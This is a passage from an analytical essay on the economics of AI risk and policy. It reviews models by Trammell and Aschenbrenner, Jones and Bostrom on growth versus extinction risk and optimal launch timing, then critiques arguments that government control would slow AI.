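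Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth rules out survival. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time, as safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. If technology grows slowly, safety measures outpace it and humanity may survive. If technology grows faster but safety measures improve no faster than before, the chance of survival falls to zero. This seems the more worrying case for AI, since researchers may need years to learn how to control a new kind of system, and legislatures will need years to respond to it. It therefore matters a great deal whether faster AI development also speeds up safety work.

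Another weak point is the model's reliance on a planner, since real governments compete with one another. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can overturn their result. They also stress that the result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because growth in their model makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

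### State risk and transition risk

Everything above concerns state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity remains in a dangerous condition. For example, each year with nuclear arsenals carries some chance of war. Transition risk comes from the passage to a new technology, such as the first test of a machine that nobody knows how to control. An interviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books asked Ord about state risks, which call for speed, and transition risks, which call for careful management. Ord describes the present as a uniquely dangerous stretch that humanity has to get across, not a cliff from which we can simply step back.

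Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Without a policy response, there are three cases.

| Value of ζ | What it means | Effect of going faster |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Experiments are safer when they happen close together | Lowers cumulative risk |
| Exactly 1 | Each experiment carries a fixed risk, whatever the pace | None |
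| Above 1 | Experiments are more dangerous when they happen close together | Raises cumulative risk |

When ζ is 1, as in economist Charles Jones's models, a delay does not change the odds of survival, because humanity runs the same risk later. Stopping permanently raises those odds by avoiding the remaining experiments. If transition risk is the only risk, permanent stagnation is therefore the safest path, which is the reverse of the result for state risk.

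Speed is less dangerous when a planner responds sensibly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once safety spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly that spending reduces the hazard. With their illustrative values of 2 for β and 1.5 for γ, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. But in their simulation, serious safety spending starts only in about 25 years. If we take that timeline literally, the threshold today is still 1. The formula also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works like this, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

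Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour growth more strongly in the later version of their paper (2025). In the summary published with it, they write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They are more guarded in a passage of the paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM. There they argue that faster growth raises transition risk if hazards rise more than proportionally with the rate of experiment, so the safest rate may be finite, though it stays above zero while any state risk exists. 2PM takes this to mean that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe, which does not follow, because the safest rate could be above zero and still well below the present one.

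Whether speed reduces risk also depends on which kind of risk AI poses. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, please!* that applies the model to AI policy, supposes that safe AI takes ten steps and argues that taking them in five years rather than twenty reduces the time exposed to danger. This treats AI as a state risk. But when Trammell and Aschenbrenner presented the paper to economists in January 2025, their slides listed "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. If the main danger is switching on the first system that can outwit its makers, going faster does not shorten the exposure, and it may leave less time to prepare.

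AI probably poses both state risks, which build up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, and transition risks, which come from a particular change. A freely available model that helps people design viruses is a state risk because it is dangerous every year it circulates, while the arrival of the first superintelligence would be a transition risk. AI could also lower other state risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development, and a pause would postpone that help. These points don't make a general case for speed or for delay. The growth model is also of little use for judging a pause confined to frontier AI, because other technology would keep advancing.

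### What would a slower frontier forfeit in practice?

Mathematics provides the clearest recent evidence of what new models can add. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a year. If developers had stopped improving their models at the end of 2025, most of the 32 would probably still be open.

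The value of the answers outside mathematics is harder to judge. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, overturned a long-standing assumption about how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992, which saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, before any overhead. The discovery matters because other results rested on the assumption, but it will speed up few programs. In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medal winners (Tao and colleagues, 2026) accept that AI can solve major problems but hold that the real goal is understanding, for which solutions are only a proxy. A year's delay would have made mathematicians wait a year longer for the solutions, but it might have set back their understanding by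 rather less than a year.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, since a computer can check a proof as soon as it exists. A new medicine, by contrast, has to go through clinical trials. Researchers first give it to a few people to see whether it is safe, then to more people to find a dose that works, and finally to a large group to compare it with another treatment or a placebo. Most candidates fail. Better models may help researchers pick more promising candidates and waste fewer trials, but they cannot shorten a five-year survival trial to two years, because researchers have to wait to see who survives.

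Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. A model that made discovery instantaneous would bring the drug forward by four years, and an even better model would bring it forward no further. How much delaying AI would harm medicine depends on what is holding the drug up, although people sometimes infer from this limit that the harm would be small. If nobody can find the drug without the new model, delaying the model by a year delays the drug by a year, however long the trials take. If promising drugs are already waiting for money, doctors and volunteers, a new candidate would have to wait too, and a year's delay to the model may do patients almost no harm. In that case, they would gain more from additional trial capacity or faster reviews, such as those the FDA achieved after 1993, than from a better model.

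Some other gains need no new models either. A hospital without software for drafting letters, or a school without a tutoring program, can benefit from models already on sale. The obstacles are cost, training, poor data, local rules or distrust. These gains would continue during a pause in frontier development, so counting them as losses overstates the harm of a pause. But better models are needed to handle problems that no current model can solve and to automate most of a scientist's work, which MacAskill hopes would let society escape stagnation.

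The form of a restriction therefore affects what is lost. A limit on training new frontier models gives up the discoveries those models would have produced, but it lets hospitals and schools keep the models they have. A limit on release alone may give up fewer discoveries than one would expect, since an internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind the 3SUM result, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams. Such a limit would still keep outside researchers from using a model like that on problems that don't interest the company. An order that withdraws released models, like the export order of June 2026, takes away tools that users already have.

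## How much catastrophic risk is faster progress worth?

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for the benefits of AI. Their answers range from none to more than 90%, mainly because they make different assumptions about what those benefits would be. People who are already rich have little reason to risk their lives for higher incomes, but they might accept a considerable risk for much longer lives. The calculations also depend on how quickly AI would become safer if developers waited, which nobody has measured.

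### What higher incomes are worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that society can switch on for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a chance δ that it kills everyone. Society chooses the number of years, *T*. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so people either die or enjoy the higher consumption from then on. Expected welfare is proportional to

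e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*)

where *c* is consumption after *T* years of growth and *u*(*c*) is the utility, or wellbeing, that it brings. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the best choice of *T*.

Running the AI a little longer risks the loss of everything, which costs δ × *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by a fraction *g*, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain:

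*u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for an average American today, because a year of life is usually valued at about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The figure rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from extra money.

Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, growth divided by risk is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption, so society should never switch the AI on. Society should run the AI only if the risk is below about 1.7% a year.

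How long the AI should run at a 1% risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk | If the risk is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | Never run it |
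| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | Never run it |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | Never run it |

With log utility, a planner should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1%, but refuse the AI altogether if it is 2%. Nobody can estimate the risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%, and Jones calls both values "completely made up". With γ at 2 or 3, which many economists find more realistic, the planner is cautious in either case.

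Under this rule, the acceptable risk also depends on a person's income. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, so that person should accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. To someone who consumes twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years' consumption, and even a 1% risk is too high. Jones concludes more generally that the poor have more reason to gamble than the rich.

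### Why longer lives change the answer

AI that speeds up growth might also speed up medical progress. Jones adds this possibility in a second model, where society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality either stays the same or halves. The table gives the largest risk a planner should accept.

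| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth adds little to utility. On the scale Jones uses, an average American's life today has a utility of 6 per year, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that last point, so a planner would be foolish to risk many lives for the rest.

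Longer life has no such ceiling, because each additional year adds another 6 or 7 points. With the discounting Jones assumes, halving mortality raises the value of the future from 50 years to about 67. A planner should accept a 25% risk of extinction for that alone, since three-quarters of 67 is about 50. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so a reduction in one can directly offset an increase in the other.

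If AI does not reduce mortality, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk, and the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero as the discount rate falls. But when AI halves mortality, Jones finds that a very low discount rate pushes the acceptable risk above 90%. The example holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever, and the planner counts all the additional people.

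This result assumes that the only choice is between AI now and AI never. If society could have the same medicine twenty years later at a lower risk, someone who cares about distant generations would lose very little by waiting, as Bostrom argued in 2003. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI until its risk stops falling, and that his calculations would apply only from then on.

### Ordinary growth and short pauses

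Jones's first model assumes that incomes don't grow while the AI is off. Houlden's extension of it, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024), assumes that they still grow by 2% a year. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a risk of 1% a year, this change shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. The effect is smaller in most other cases, though in one of them the AI is no longer worth running at all.

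Houlden also considers a six-month pause before the launch of an AI that brings 30% growth at a risk of 1% a year. Safety work during the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the safety work achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause adds 3.3% to the discounted value of the future, while in the cases where it lowers welfare, the loss is around 0.4%. γ probably matters because a planner with a low γ runs the AI for decades, so the reduction in yearly risk adds up, while a planner with a high γ runs it so briefly that there is little risk to remove.

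Houlden then calculated the best length of pause. The original table showed few cases in which a pause was worthwhile, but in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code and said that a corrected version shows more.

### Spending money instead of time

A society can also reduce the risk by paying for safety work while development continues. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per head.

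How much of this a government should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones cautiously guesses that it is 0.01, and assumes a 1% extinction risk and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8% of GDP.

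Jones's main estimate of the best level of spending is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. He assumes that safety work could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. To allow for uncertainty, he also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of them, and the average best level was 8.1%. In a third of them it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. These estimates give no weight to future generations.

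The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that such spending would be wise. He let the extinction risk vary evenly between 0% and 2%, for example, and someone who thinks the highest plausible risk is 0.1% would get a different answer. Still, his figures far exceed present budgets. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, while the federal center that tests frontier models has $15 million.

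Companies also have too little incentive to fill that gap, since most of the people a disaster would kill are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Jones suggests considering a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. A government could impose such a tax without deciding who may build AI or when they may release it.

### Bostrom's 97% threshold

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence takes the person-affecting view and counts years of life instead of income. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

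(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The threshold is high because success would add so many years of life. If it added only 20, the threshold would fall to 33%. The calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, which few people do. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. With the type of utility function he uses for lifespans, someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life should accept at most about a 42% chance for the full 1,400 years.

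### How long to wait

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of launching later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom's timing model includes it, using four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
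- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

If the launch comes after *t* years, life expectancy is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the slope of *E*(*t*) to zero gives the best waiting time:

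*t*∗ = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now. Equivalently, society should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). Above that level, waiting prevents more deaths from a failed launch than it allows from ordinary causes.

When the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is about 19%, so an initial risk of 20% calls for a wait of eight months and an initial risk of 50% for 9.4 years. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, the level is 69%, and the formula gives an immediate launch in both cases. Slower progress on safety can favor an earlier launch because waiting then reduces the risk only slightly, while people die in the meantime.

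The best time to launch can still be very dangerous. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the formula puts the best time at about nine years, when launching would still have a 32% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one after another. He discounts later years of life by 3% a year, assumes life after the launch is twice as good, and finally adds a moderate aversion to risk. The waiting times below are for an initial risk of 50%.

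| Assumptions | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| With discounting | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| With discounting and a better life | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| With discounting, a better life and risk aversion | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

He concludes that such changes do not overturn the basic result. That is fair when safety improves quickly, since the wait stays between about seven and eleven years. When safety improves slowly, the wait ranges from zero to three decades, depending on choices about discounting and quality of life that reasonable people disagree about.

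### How many people die while we wait?

Bostrom gets his death rate of 2.5% a year by converting an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly chance of death. The actual rate is about 0.75%, so his model overstates deaths in the first year by a factor of more than three. The chance of dying rises steeply with age, and most people alive today are young enough to survive a ten-year delay.

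The corrections that follow are not Bostrom's. Replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in his formula lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years. This overcorrects, because a constant death rate of 0.75% would give people another 133 years on average. The death rate among people alive today rises as they age, since nobody new joins the group. A rate that starts at 0.75% and grows by just under 4% of itself each year fits both the current number of deaths and the average of 40 years people have left. With that rate, the wait is a little over eight years.

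| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk | Constant 2.5% (Bostrom) | Constant 0.75% | 0.75%, rising with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 11.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 20.1 years | 14.9 years |
| 1% | 20% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | 50% | Launch now | 25.6 years | 7.7 years |

A government would probably also count children born during the wait. They keep the average death rate low, which moves the answer back towards the longer times that a constant rate of 0.75% gives.

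Bostrom's appendices do not deal with the problem. One lets mortality change, but only once, when AGI becomes available, and none models people's ages. The correction doesn't change his point that people alive today would lose from a permanent delay. But a legislature can write a law and a regulator can learn how to enforce it in eight years, which they could not do in eight months.

Averages also hide a conflict between generations. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, and the formula shows how much more. If a launch carries a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want it now. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low mortality that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so for now they lose no life expectancy by waiting, and the launch becomes safer.

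### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, a delay matters mainly because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. The same formula gives a rough answer if *m*₀ stands for that danger instead of individual deaths. If the danger is 0.1% a year and a successful launch removes it, society should wait until the risk from launching falls below 1%. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's own version.

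*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) contains an earlier calculation of this kind. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Binder therefore worries that spreading safety techniques might sometimes increase the danger to humanity, presumably because they could lower the risk to a level that a selfish developer would accept but humanity should not.

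Even partly adopting the impersonal view can change the answer. One reader of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With Bostrom's figures and an initial risk of 20%, they could wait about 11 years instead of eight months, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

### Who may accept the risk?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, which a patient agrees to, without mentioning consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

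Bostrom answered a similar criticism in the online discussion of his paper. He wrote that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient who then decides. He also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give any company or government the right to act on the result.

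National control would not solve this problem. A government answers at most to its own citizens, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If the US government took over the leading developers and launched a superintelligence, the other 96% would have no more say than if a company had done so. Häggström's standard would require something closer to a worldwide agreement.

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what people want. He expects that the average person would be baffled if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and would refuse even 1%. Bostrom accepts that people care about more than their own lifespan. Many want their children to have long lives, which favours waiting, but also want their parents to survive, which favours speed. He thinks the two may roughly cancel out.

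The sharpest disagreement is about people who do not exist yet. Häggström finds it alarming that Bostrom, whose earlier work drew so much attention to future generations, put off considering them until a later paper that might never come. Bostrom says that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it is worth working out because it may form part of a more plausible view. He adds that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic is right about that difference, which matters here because Bostrom's formula gives no weight to the loss of later generations.

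### Killing 97% to save 3%

Another reader attacked the 97% threshold with a thought experiment. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the fraction of the population that dies. Under his arithmetic, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

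Jones makes the same assumption. In his models, a disaster that kills a tenth of the population is exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, since both give each person a 10% chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and that this could justify more caution than his figures suggest.

Bostrom replied that the threshold is only the risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable on that basis would be highly misleading. He also thought killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. The reader's bargain would also leave people with wildly unequal lives, which some would count against it.

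The point about killing counts somewhat against the comparison, but less so as the risk grows. A developer who launches a system that will very probably kill everyone is doing more than letting technology advance. The point about inequality also has an awkward consequence, since in the 97% of cases where Bostrom's gamble fails, people are equal only because everyone is dead. The thought experiment does show that a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify imposing a risk on people, though it does not refute the arithmetic.

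### Which inputs has anyone measured?

| Input | Values in the models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present death rate | 1% a year (Jones) or 2.5% (Bostrom) | Measured at about 0.75% |
| Value of a year of life | Six years' consumption | Estimated from much smaller risks |
| Growth with AI | 10%, 30% or infinite | Assumed |
| Chance of extinction | 1% or 2% a year (Jones), or 1% to 99% at launch (Bostrom) | Assumed |
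| Death rate after success | 0.5% a year (Jones) or 0.07% (Bostrom) | Assumed |
| Yearly fall in the risk from safety work | 0% to 99% | Assumed |
| Effect of safety spending | From none to nearly complete | Assumed |

There are at least surveys about the chance of extinction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded. These estimates are opinions that the researchers could not check against past cases, because there are none.

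Even the better-supported inputs go beyond the evidence for them. The standard value of life comes from ordinary dangers that kill a few people at a time, and it may not apply to a danger that could kill everyone. Health economists have estimated how much people value additional years by asking about lives of normal length, but Bostrom uses those estimates for lives of more than a thousand years.

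All the models also simplify what happens if AI goes wrong. They assume that failure kills everyone, which leaves out both milder failures and outcomes that people might consider worse than death, such as permanent enslavement. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone, in which case a higher chance of misalignment would be tolerable. The models also assume that all gains in longevity come from AI, although ordinary medicine might achieve some of them. Bostrom says it could make sense to wait as long as 50 years if treatments for ageing were coming anyway.

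How quickly waiting reduces the risk is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on what people do with the time. If researchers learn a great deal during a pause, waiting several years can be worthwhile even for people who care only about those now alive. If they learn nothing, the risk never falls, and under Bostrom's basic model it is best to launch immediately for any initial risk up to 97%. By this reasoning, a government that can halt development but cannot get better safety work done would delay AI without making it safer.

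## Why would government control slow AI down?

In the models above, a planner delays AI because waiting makes it safer. Critics of government control mostly fear an unintended delay with no safety benefit. They expect officials who set out only to supervise AI to end up slowing it, perhaps permanently. Their argument combines at least six causal claims, and one can accept some and reject others.

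Nearly all of these claims come from three recent writers. In a June 2026 R Street essay against government control, Adam Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery, which officials would replace with procedures and favours. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025), who teaches at Oxford, argues from economic history that centralised bureaucracies are good at catching up with existing technology but bad at inventing what comes next.

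The economist Tyler Cowen bases his case in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (The Free Press, March 2026) on what governments are able to do. According to a summary, TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that private companies built the strongest models even in China and that governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software. Cowen's earlier *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023) warned that a pause would politicise AI and could drive talent away. He does give the state a role as a customer, and the closing passage of the 2026 article, which he reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), calls for "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement".

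| Claim | How it would slow AI | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials lack dispersed knowledge | They back the wrong projects and uses | Thierer, Frey |
| Fewer independent attempts | Good ideas go untried | Thierer, Frey |
| Regulators protect the firms they oversee | Newcomers cannot displace established companies | Thierer |
| Secrecy | Researchers cannot build on each other's work | None directly, though Frey makes a related point about private firms |
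| Political aims displace technical ones | Companies work to please officials | Thierer, Frey, Cowen |
| Private capital and staff leave | Developers lose computing power and expertise | Thierer on capital, Cowen mainly on staff |

### What officials cannot know

The claim about knowledge comes from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), in which the economist Friedrich Hayek asked how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change constantly and are lost when someone summarises them in statistics, so a central planner never receives them. Prices solve part of this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without having to know why.

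This argument applies most clearly to the uses of AI. No official could work out which of a million offices would benefit from a model that reads invoices, and the developer doesn't know either until customers try it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners, it went two weeks without learning from anyone else's use of the model.

Hayek's argument applies less well to training frontier models. He conceded that suitably chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. Much of what a developer needs to know to train a large model is scientific knowledge, and few organisations have it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the commercial race as one between a handful of companies. Inside each company, managers decide which team gets the chips, much as a planner would.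 Hayek called monopoly a halfway house between central planning and competition. With about five developers, frontier AI is not a monopoly, but it is closer to one than to the thousands of entrepreneurs in Thierer's essay.

Some forms of control also require much less knowledge than others. An official running a national project has to choose between research ideas, while one checking whether a model helps people make weapons has to understand that danger, and needs to know about the model's other uses only if the law requires weighing benefits against risks.

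### Fewer attempts at the next breakthrough

Frey argues that nobody can tell in advance which idea will work, so a society should let many people try, as Silicon Valley did and its Soviet imitation near Moscow did not. For example, suppose one project has a 20% chance of finding an important new method within a few years. If five such projects succeed or fail independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one finds it. A government that merged them would need to raise the single project's chance from 20% to 67% to do as well. But if all five follow the same approach and succeed or fail together, their combined chance is still 20%, and merging them would not reduce it.

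Today's developers probably fall somewhere in between. They train broadly similar models and hire from one another, but they disagree about methods, and people who disagree strongly enough can leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now makes some of the best models. This supports Thierer's observation that some of the leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. A ban on private development would have prevented Anthropic's rise. A licence required only for the most capable models would have let it start, though it might have made building those models more expensive.

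Frey also argues that large companies cannot get much further by making models bigger. He says large language models scored about 5% on ARC, a reasoning test made of visual puzzles, while leaner methods that search through possible programs scored over 20%. He does not name the version of the test, but his figures fit the original, from 2019. They were out of date when he published them in September 2025, because OpenAI's o3 model had scored about 76% on that version in December 2024.

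The test's designers have since released two harder versions. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 scored only 3% on the first of these in May 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it. The same model scored 70.3% on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, and 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the organisers, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Frey's other example, that machines struggle with physical tasks such as walking a trail, has weakened too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

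So the large developers' models had not reached a dead end. Frey's broader claim about experiment holds up better, because size alone did not produce the improvement. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, which was a new approach. But OpenAI was one of the best-funded companies in the industry, which suggests that a few large competitors can run at least some of the experiments Frey wants.

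### Regulators and the companies they need

The economist Alfred Kahn studied electricity, telephone and transport companies whose prices the US government controlled. His book *The Economics of Regulation* describes such regulation as replacing competition with government orders. The regulator usually decides only once who may serve the public, then tends to rely on the same companies for decades. It can set minimum standards and punish bad service, but Kahn thought it much less able to judge whether service was improving fast enough, and without competitors there is little to compare the company with.

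Thierer quotes Kahn's argument that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under pressure "to protect the health of the companies it regulates", and gradually treats their interests as the public's. In the late 1970s President Carter appointed Kahn to the board that regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the only effective solution was to abolish the board.

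How well this applies to AI depends on the regulator's duties. Kahn's regulators had to keep electricity and telephone service running, so they could not let the companies fail. An agency that only stops dangerous releases has no such duty, and it needn't fix prices or limit the number of licences. The state is more likely to protect established companies if it holds shares in a developer or its armed forces depend on one company's models, because it then loses if a newcomer wins. The American defence memorandum of June 2026 reduces that risk somewhat by requiring agencies to use several suppliers.

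Kahn was also less pessimistic than Thierer's use of his account suggests. He noted that a regulated monopoly can often recover the cost of improvements from its customers, so it may spend too much on better service. He doubted that this encouraged improvement as reliably as competition does, but it means that a company protected from rivals can still improve.

Private companies can keep out newcomers without a regulator's help. Frey warns that dominant American firms also threaten innovation. By his figures, the alliance between Microsoft and OpenAI controlled about 70% of the commercial market for language models in 2025, and Nvidia supplied about 92% of the specialised chips for training them. The largest companies have also been buying stakes in promising start-ups. Microsoft and OpenAI's share may have fallen since, because OpenAI's rivals have grown stronger. In the consumer market,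 Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*.

Frey wants governments to protect competition instead of favouring particular firms, and he credits American antitrust law with opening up the computer and telephone industries. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, likewise argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive. These arguments count against both a single state project and leaving a few companies free to buy up their challengers.

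### Secrecy

Ideas spread when researchers publish them or take them to a new employer. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. A government that treated AI as a weapon might have classified the paper. It would also restrict who could work on the technology and what they could say after they left.

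Companies keep secrets too. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not reveal the model's size, training data or training method. But commercial secrets are harder to keep than classified ones. An engineer who took classified knowledge to a rival could go to prison, while one who moves between companies may take along years of experience, including knowledge of what failed. Non-compete clauses stop employees from joining or founding a rival, and Frey complains that they obstruct the flow of practical knowledge. But California, where many of the leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most of them.

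A classified national project would probably slow the spread of ideas, which some of its supporters would want because they fear misuse. Most weaker forms of control would have little effect on publication. Disclosure laws such as California's help spread safety methods, because they make companies publish plans that rivals can read.

### Political aims

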